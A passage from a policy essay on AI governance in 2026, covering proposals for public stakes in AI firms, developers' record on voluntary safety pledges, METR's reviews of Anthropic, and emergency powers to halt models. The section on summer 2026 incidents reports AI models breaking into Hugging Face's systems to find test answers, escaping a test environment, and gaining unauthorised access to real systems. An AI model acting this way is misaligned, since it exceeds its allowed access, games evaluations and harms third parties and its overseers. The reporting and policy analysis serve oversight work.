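Several critics compared the paper with OpenAI's lobbying. Salvaggio's Tech Policy Press article, *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (2026), called the paper marketing copy presented as policy proposals. He noted that OpenAI had lobbied Newsom to veto SB 1047, which contained audits, incident reports and a public computing cluster much like those OpenAI now favoured. He allowed that the company might have objected to the bill's details or to its being a state law. He also thought OpenAI wanted the public to fund safety work that the company had neglected. By his account, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence, gave the team 1–2%, and then dissolved it.

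Nemitz (2026), a former European Commission director, made a similar case in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’*. He cited an investigation that found OpenAI and other companies had helped weaken the EU's Code of Practice. He also objected that OpenAI's paper proposed no compulsory disclosure of data centres' energy and water use. Without it, the public can't tell whether data centres cover their own costs. This is his most useful complaint, because a legislature could address it in a single clause.

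Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that reforms this large would not "emerge as an organic alternative" and called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism" (Goldman 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). He worried that talk of a new social contract could distract from opposition to rules that legislators might pass. He wanted the industry to put its lobbying money behind the agenda. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI liked the proposals on audits and incident reports but pointed to OpenAI executives' role in a political group campaigning against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act.

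This record is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI will advocate for its own proposals, but legislators can adopt near-miss reporting regardless of who suggested it. OpenAI's conduct in Illinois was also mixed, since it backed both the failed liability shield and the law requiring annual audits.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that OpenAI wanted too much government involvement. In *Welcome to the Machine*, Crews (2026) argues that the entanglement of business and the state is a more immediate danger than badly behaved companies. He would bar the federal government from subsidising favoured technologies and rely on contracts and private insurance to manage much of the risk. He also argues that past regulation made industries brittle, citing the ransomware attack that shut down the Colonial Pipeline in 2021. The example is poor because federal cybersecurity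 guidelines for pipelines were voluntary until after the attack. He is more persuasive when he warns that subsidies and partnerships tend to favour companies that are already well placed.

OpenAI responds that the ideas were "intentionally early and exploratory" and that it invited others to challenge or choose among them. Altman later wrote in the *Financial Times* that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules". Neither reply addresses the complaint that the company had committed almost nothing of its own. OpenAI came closer to addressing it that summer, when it discussed giving the government some of its shares.

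### How much a public stake would pay

OpenAI's talks with the Trump administration about a 5% stake were at a very early stage, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). OpenAI hoped other laboratories would give similar stakes. Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt.

If a company is worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake is worth $50 billion, or about $147 for each of 340 million people. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would send each person about $6. Even if the public owned the entire company, the annual payment would be about $118. The table compares this with larger holdings. The $14 trillion value it uses for the whole AI industry is based on Senator Bernie Sanders's estimate that half of the industry is worth $7 trillion.

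| Public holding | Total value | Value per person | Yearly payment per person at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of one $1 trillion company | $50 billion | $147 | $6 |
| 5% of the industry | $700 billion | $2,059 | $82 |
| 20% of the industry | $2.8 trillion | $8,235 | $329 |
| 50% of the industry | $7 trillion | $20,588 | $824 |

How large a stake the fund needs depends on its purpose. Prospect puts American workers' earnings in 2024 at almost $12 trillion. To replace 1% of that, a fund would have to pay $120 billion a year. If it paid out 4% of its assets a year, it would need $3 trillion, or roughly a fifth of the industry's value. The donations under discussion, which Fortune (2026) put at 1% to 5%, are far too small to do that. Each payment could be larger if the fund paid only people who had lost work. The $2 billion a year that gives everyone $6 would give 100,000 displaced workers $20,000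 each.

Sanders's bill, introduced on 18 June 2026, is much more ambitious. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* promises a 5% annual dividend that could pay everyone more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, but the bill does not explain where the cash would come from. It bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares, so the fund would depend on dividends from the companies. Large American companies pay out little more than 1% of their market value each year, and fast-growing ones often pay nothing. At 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion a year, or about $206 a person. Congress would also have to appropriate the money before anyone was paid.

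### Government as a shareholder

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax each company by requiring it to issue enough new shares to give the fund half of the total. A founder who owned 10% of a company would then own 5%. The tax would apply to AI businesses with more than $200 million in annual receipts, including chipmakers, data-centre operators and robotics firms as well as developers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Companies that also do other work would have to split off their AI business. According to a summary of the act, they would have 90 days to do this, which is hardly enough time to divide a company like Google.

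Sanders wants control as well as money. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and appoint directors, who could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit without risking lawsuits. With half the votes, the commission could block most decisions that go to shareholders. Its board seats might also let it delay a model that officials had no legal power to stop.

The commission would have some protection from outside pressure. The president could dismiss members only for cause, members could not hold shares in AI companies, and no more than four could belong to one party. However, the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would write all the lists of candidates. When one party held both chambers, its leaders would also choose the candidates for the other party's seats.

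In a June survey that Schena describes, about seven in ten Americans supported transferring half the companies' stock. CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* describes Sanders's bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and the companies would probably challenge it in court as a seizure of property without compensation. David Sacks called the proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). The Office of Sen. Kelly has proposed a fund that AI companies would pay into, which could raise money without giving the government shareholder votes.

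Federal shareholding is no longer unusual under Trump. Schena counts 30 deals worth $27 billion since January 2025, including the purchase of 9.9% of Intel, whose shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026. But no rule sets out how the profits from such deals must be used, so income from AI shares would not necessarily go to people who lost their jobs to AI. The Intel deal also relied on an existing law that subsidises chipmaking, whereas a stake in an AI laboratory would probably need a new act of Congress.

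### Public computing, public models and a "CERN for AI"

A government could instead spend money on computing capacity that researchers and public agencies can use. California's SB 1047 would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. SB 53 revived it, but only as a plan that depends on future funding. In 2023, a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot the next year. The proposed sum is about half of one percent of the Stargate budget. It could pay for a lot of safety research on existing models but would not let academics train a frontier model.

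In 2024 Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal made a broader case for AI owned and operated by the government, arguing that public agencies should not depend on a few contractors for systems important to national security. Switzerland has shown that a public model is feasible on a smaller scale. In September 2025 two of its universities and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with open weights, code and training data. Judging by its published size, the largest version took roughly 6×10^24 operations to train, about 6% of the usual American threshold for a frontier model. A model like this can serve schools, courts and researchers, but it gives officials little direct experience with the most dangerous systems.

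Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want to pool countries' money to close that gap. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets European countries share machines that few could afford alone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed an AI equivalent in 2017. A joint laboratory could study dangerous models without having to sell them, and its members would have less reason to race one another. But CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results and avoid military work. An AI laboratory would need much stricter secrecy, because publishing the weights of a model that could help design a pathogen would spread the danger the laboratory was meant to study. Its members would also have to trust one another with the material it kept secret.

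The European Commission also compared its planned AI "gigafactories" to CERN. These are large computing centres that public and private investors would finance together. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for them. Its original plan, the AI Continent Action Plan of that April, was for up to five, or about €4 billion each if all five were built. The fund was less than a tenth of what OpenAI and its partners plan to spend on Stargate. The Action Plan also aimed to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, which would take much more money.

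The gigafactories would give European developers somewhere to train models, but would not by themselves produce a public model. They could support safety policy if the Commission reserved some capacity for outside testers, or required developers to accept inspections in return for subsidised computing. Developers that disliked the terms could rent computing elsewhere, so the conditions would mainly bind companies that needed the subsidy.

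Nationalisation would go further than any of these. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, because private companies could not protect it from foreign spies. A single public project could also slow down without losing ground to a domestic rival. But it would give one administration control of the most powerful models and remove the separation between the people who build a system and the officials who judge whether it is safe. A smaller public stake could weaken that separation too.

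### Whether an owner can regulate

Axios points out that if the government owned part of OpenAI, it would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit the company's models. If an emergency order cut the value of a $1 trillion company by 10%, a 5% stake would lose $5 billion, or about $15 per American, which few officials would weigh heavily against a catastrophe. Under Sanders's plan, a 10% fall across the industry would cut a promised payment of about $1,030 by about $103. A stake large enough to matter to households would also give voters a reason to resent safety decisions that reduced its value.

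The US government already has a large interest in these companies' success, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. Owning shares would give it a stronger interest in some companies than in others. If it owned 5% of OpenAI and none of a new competitor, it would gain when customers chose OpenAI over the competitor. Officials can also see a share price fall within minutes of a decision, whereas tax receipts change slowly and for many reasons.

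Evidence from other industries suggests that governments regulate what they own less strictly. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities under American environmental law. The public ones broke the rules more often and were less likely to be penalised. Taxpayers or customers bear the burden of a fine on a public utility, and the utility's managers have political allies. These were fully public bodies, so the result applies more to nationalisation than to a 5% stake.

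The General Motors case is harder to interpret. The Treasury took about 61% of the carmaker in 2009. In 2010 the federal road-safety agency decided not to investigate a defect in GM cars that the company later linked to 124 deaths. GM began its recall in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares. The timing suggests that government ownership may have discouraged action, but poor engineering analysis is at least as good an explanation, because the agency had also declined to investigate in 2007, when the government owned no GM shares.

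Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies that the government took over in 2008, show more clearly what can happen when a government takes a company's profits. From 2013 to 2019 the Treasury took nearly all of their earnings, which left them almost no reserve against losses. In 2016 the head of their regulator publicly called this lack of capital their most serious risk, even though his agency had agreed to the arrangement. An AI fund that relied on large annual dividends could similarly take money that a developer should spend on security and testing.

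A separate regulator can be strict with a publicly owned company. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority shut all five of its operating nuclear reactors over safety problems, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would not let them restart until it was satisfied with the repairs. One reactor stayed closed until 2007. The commission had no stake in the authority's electricity sales and did not answer to its managers.

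The EU separates enforcement from promotion less completely. The AI Office enforces the AI Act but also has staff who promote European AI, and the Commission above it is helping to finance the gigafactories. If a European developer trained a risky model in one of them, the Commission would have to decide whether to restrict a model that its own investment had helped produce.

The same problem could arise in Washington if AI companies gave shares to the Commerce Department, which holds the government's Intel shares. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models, so the Secretary would be both the companies' shareholder and their regulator. Congress could avoid this by giving the Treasury non-voting shares in a broad fund and putting the safety regulator in an independent agency. It would then have to give up the control Sanders wants the shares to provide and rely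 on the regulator for safety.

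## Do developers keep safety promises that no law enforces?

If developers reliably kept their safety promises, most of the auditing, testing and licensing that legislators have proposed would add costs but little safety. Companies have made such promises since 2023, so there is now a record to check. They have tested their models, published a good deal and admitted some embarrassing failures. But several have withdrawn their promise to stop if a model became too dangerous, which could have cost them more than any other.

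### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, including on outside testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated images. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each of the 16 companies on them, using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

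The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public safety information with the government.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, and the companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments. A company with excellent security might sensibly say little about it. Other scores were too high. Eight companies got full marks for labelling audio and images although they made no models that produce either. Leaving out those points would lower the average only to 50%.

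Vague wording in the commitments is harder to correct for. The companies had promised to work on "protecting children", and Meta earned that point by working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also can't show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would presumably have done so anyway to sell the models.

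The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check, because publication was part of the promise. The twenty signatories promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris the following February. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had still not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories. One of the three, Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had none in June 2026. A 40% failure rate is poor, since a framework takes some staff time to write but need not delay any product.

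Many companies that did publish frameworks left themselves wide discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and the study assessed companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct. But a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the demanding criteria don't fully explain the low scores.

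Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. This vagueness limits what any study of compliance can find, and it also makes SB 53 hard to enforce.

### Withdrawn promises to pause

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a company survey up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies the institute had also graded the previous winter, only Meta improved, while OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek got worse.

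The grades depend heavily on how much safety the graders think is enough. The institute is an advocacy group, and one panel member, Sneha Revanur, runs another, Encode. Each grade is an average, and the institute keeps individual experts' marks confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the panelists disagreed.

It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger line. This finding requires less trust, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's policy. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

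Anthropic's change was the most striking, because it had done more than any other company to popularise such promises. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. Version 3.0, in February 2026, withdrew that commitment. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that a unilateral promise no longer made sense when competitors were pressing ahead. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such adjustment and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

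The companies argue, reasonably, that if the most careful laboratory stops and the others don't, the world gets the same dangerous models a little later, from people who worry about them less. But competitors will nearly always be pressing ahead when a pause would be expensive, so a promise that lapses when they do offers very little protection. If four companies each agree to stop unless another continues, any one of them can release the other three from their promises by continuing. Stelling and colleagues had warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the whole industry.

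The companies' explanation also undermines the case for relying on promises. They are saying, in effect, that they can't keep this promise unless others do too, which is an argument for common legal limits, even if those would not bind Chinese laboratories.

Smaller revisions can matter too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy since the previous report. There are good reasons to revise thresholds as the science improves, but Anthropic sets and revises its own and judges whether a model has crossed them, so outside reviews of its judgement are useful.

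### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic more closely than any other outside group has publicly reviewed a developer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to take part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against the companies' wishes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

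In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it did neither.

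Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about its models as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

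A model that is safe because it isn't very capable becomes less safe as it improves, so the speed of improvement matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined that speed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Its access was much wider than in the October review, but according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it still did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

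METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains why METR thought this understated the change. In the private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but a reader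 could have taken it to mean 1.2. In Anthropic's defence, it had also written privately that its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

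Outsiders can't easily check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its assessment of acceleration. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, and perhaps even a safety reason, since techniques that speed up one laboratory would also speed up a careless competitor. But it means that the same documents often contain both the evidence of danger and the company's trade secrets. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Without that right, readers would not have known how much was missing.

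### What one company's consent shows

Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing outside criticism, since a company that only wanted to look safe could have chosen a much easier reviewer than METR. It let METR publish the finding that Anthropic's safety case was inadequate while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. On 15 October, it announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors. It also gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* by 春夏冬 (2026).

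Before either autumn review appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check, because it was too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic could take away any authority it had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to decline the work.

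The autumn reviews partly answer this criticism, since METR was evidently willing to say unwelcome things despite the friendships involved. But they don't address the evaluators' lack of authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave. Anthropic's consent is also not evidence about xAI, which did not take part in the spring pilot. Companies that agree to reviews probably have less to fear from them than companies that don't.

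In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) raised the separate problem that companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an evaluator could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An auditor's verdict therefore involves a lot of judgement, and other researchers can't improve on it unless they can see the evidence. A government inspector with a legal right of entry would not need a company's consent, but could leave the public just as uninformed, as the classified tests under the June order already do.

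### The incidents of summer 2026

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model used only inside the company. They had been looking for the answers to a hacking test they were taking. Several more disclosures followed.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed | What they disclosed |
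|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had compromised its infrastructure |
| 20 July | OpenAI | It had paused an unreleased model that escaped a test environment and posted to the website GitHub |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its models had carried out the Hugging Face break-in |
| 28 July | OpenAI | Its models had also used a small number of accounts on other services |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents |
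| 4 August | UK AI Security Institute | Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's own tests |
| 26 August | OpenAI | The findings of its investigation |
| 9 September | Anthropic | Its assessment of the three incidents and a fourth, from January |

OpenAI said that its security team had noticed the activity on its own. But by the time the two companies were in contact, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intruder and begun to reconstruct what had happened. Hugging Face had also told the public first, so OpenAI deserves credit for identifying itself within about a week, but not for revealing the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation.

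Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the later, less flattering findings on 26 August, more than a month after the first announcement. A month is not long for a complicated investigation, and OpenAI had published updates in the meantime. It had also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account, and arranged for the research groups METR and Redwood Research to publish an assessment of the models' behaviour. Still, OpenAI decided when the public learned about the missed warnings.

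American frontier AI law required very little of this. State officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell outside SB 53's reporting rules, and Anthropic's cases probably did too, since the company described intrusions but no injuries. Europe's Code of Practice may have required a report to the AI Office, but the report would not have been public.

Both companies made changes as well as announcements. OpenAI deactivated the internal model and tightened its controls, accepting that this would slow its research. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the company's incidents to poor operational security and to models' willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task, and described the changes the company had made in a month. Cotra notes that both companies reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. They accepted this slowdown without a court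 order, but only after public embarrassment. A danger that nobody outside the companies had noticed would be a stronger test of their promises.

### Failures that the companies had not noticed

Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's first search covered about 141,000 records of model activity and missed some relevant ones. Staff came across these while assembling material for METR. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

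No reporting deadline would have revealed this incident sooner, because a company can't report what it doesn't know about. A duty to keep and search records might have. The incident is also one of the better arguments for outside review, since Anthropic found it while preparing to show its records to someone else.

A second lapse lasted longer. In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that until April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access. Their conversations also bypassed the logging that would have exposed the problem.

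Anthropic later had one of its own models review the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. That is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic was using its own product to check its own mistake. Anthropic published all of this in its August Risk Report, where it also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

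For eleven months, Anthropic did not keep its promise to filter dangerous requests, but anyone who asked would probably have been told that it did, by people who believed it. Studies based on company documents would not have found the failure either. An external auditor who tested the filters on every route into the model would have had a good chance of finding it. The failure was apparently an oversight at the company with the highest grade in the safety index, whereas the debate over voluntary promises tends to concentrate on bad faith.

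### Warnings from staff

Employees can see some of what outsiders can't, and several have left and issued public warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as its models approached human ability. A month later Jan Leike, who had helped lead the company's short-lived team on controlling superintelligence, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

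OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the terms after *Vox* reported them in May 2024. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

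Anthropic has had similar departures. Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Jacob Coxon, who gave a starker warning about extinction, resigned in September.

These people are not a representative sample, since contented employees seldom resign in public, and some of their warnings contain few details that an outsider could check. Some also join a competitor, as Leike did when he moved to Anthropic. But those who leave consistently blame commercial pressure, and people who have stayed now say much the same. Cotra lists Amodei, a chief executive, among the industry leaders and researchers who want to slow AI development down, so it is hard to dismiss the central worry as a grievance of former employees.

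### Disclosure by choice

Supporters of cooperation can reasonably say that the voluntary system worked over the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic admitted serious failures, told the organisations affected, paid for repairs and invited outsiders to examine them. They did most of this within weeks. A company facing large fines for every admission might have consulted its lawyers first and told Hugging Face less.

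Critics can reply that the public knows only what the companies chose to publish, and the Anthropic reviews support this point. The August report's "not yet by a factor of 2" would have gone uncorrected if METR had not read the private version. The October reviewers learned that the company's monitoring was weak from examples the public could not see. In both cases Anthropic voluntarily showed METR the evidence but chose to give everyone else a more reassuring account.

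Both readings fit the facts, but they support different policies only up to a point. The fear that penalties will discourage candour is a good reason to punish concealment much more heavily than the incident itself, as aviation authorities do when they protect pilots who report their own mistakes. It is a weak reason to leave reporting optional. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar distinction about Anthropic as a whole, which he thinks can be better than the alternatives and still not good enough.

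Optional reporting also rewards companies that don't look for problems. Anthropic searched 481 million records, disclosed four break-ins and received weeks of bad press. A competitor that never searched its records would have nothing to disclose, and its customers might well conclude that its models were safer.

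## Who should have the power to stop a model?

A developer can withdraw its own model, and in July 2026 OpenAI paused an unreleased one that had escaped a test environment. The law matters when a developer wants to continue and someone else thinks the danger is too great. The leading federal bills all give the government some power to intervene, but they differ on whether an official can stop the model first and defend the decision later, or must convince a judge while people are still using it.

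### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce act first. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary can suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a "present or impending" one. The power covers development and internal use as well as release. The Secretary could also bar only certain users or uses, or require particular safeguards. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified copies and later models trained largely on the original's outputs, so a developer can't avoid it by renaming the model.

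The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this step by giving written reasons if the danger is too imminent to wait. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts for up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and reach a decision. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. However, the Secretary also chooses the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order judges the complaint against it.

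To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one expires. The final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with facts and reasons, and a technical assessment if the department has published relevant methods. It lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but must make a new finding every time. Each order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets those conditions or the danger passes.

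A developer cannot challenge a provisional order in court until a final order has followed it, except on constitutional grounds. It can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn the order if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. A judge applying that test asks whether the Secretary had a reasonable basis for the decision, not whether the judge would have made the same one. The order normally stays in force during the case.

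A hostile administration could exploit this by suspending a model just before a major launch and letting the order lapse after 45 days, without ever having to defend its evidence in court. The Secretary does not have to publish a provisional order, although Congress must receive a copy within three days. However, the bill forbids a second provisional order against the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed.

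Defying an order costs up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts separately. If Cedar, the hypothetical giant, ignored one for 30 days, it could owe $300 million, ten times the maximum for denying its auditor access over the same period. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

In return, the bill limits the government's other options. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the emergency order as the "exclusive means" by which any federal actor could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit would apply even to the president.

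### Emergency powers in the other bills

The SAFE AI Act would also let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous model, and the Secretary's emergency powers would take effect long before the Act's safety standards. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act relies more on approval before release, so the government would need an emergency power mainly for models already in use or for dangers that the first examination missed.

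The Lieu–Moran AI Kill Switch Act is another federal proposal for shutting down a dangerous system. A legal power to stop a model is useful only if someone can carry out the order. The FRONTIER Act requires safety frameworks to cover incident response but, unlike California's vetoed SB 1047, does not specifically mention shutdown. Adding regular shutdown drills would cost little and would show whether a company could obey an emergency order within hours.

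### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic (2026) set out its position in June in the Advanced AI Framework. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduced the framework, called for giving governments legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) likened the plan to aviation regulation and contrasted it with OpenAI's plan, under which an evaluator could not block a model. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering at the time.

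Under one of the options the framework offered legislators, a government agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, or if its outside evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from deploying further models until it corrected the fault, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

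Missing reports and poor evaluations are valuable grounds because they are easy to prove. To establish that a company denied its evaluator access, a judge doesn't have to decide whether a model could cause a pandemic. These grounds also give a developer a strong reason to produce evidence, because it could not release more models while withholding what the evaluator needed.

Anthropic also suggested limits on the agency, such as requiring it to sue for any remedy. In emergencies, though, the framework allowed for a temporary restriction that could take effect at once and would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. That version would have been fairly close to the FRONTIER Act, but judges would have been involved earlier.

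Anthropic later circulated a narrower draft bill in Congress, which *Politico* published on 16 October 2026. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text, last edited on 29 September, with an empty findings section and blanks for some penalties. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations, used a $500 million revenue test, and required outside evaluations every 180 days.

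The draft let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the damage and casualty thresholds in California's law. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A missing report or an unqualified evaluator would not have been enough to block a model.

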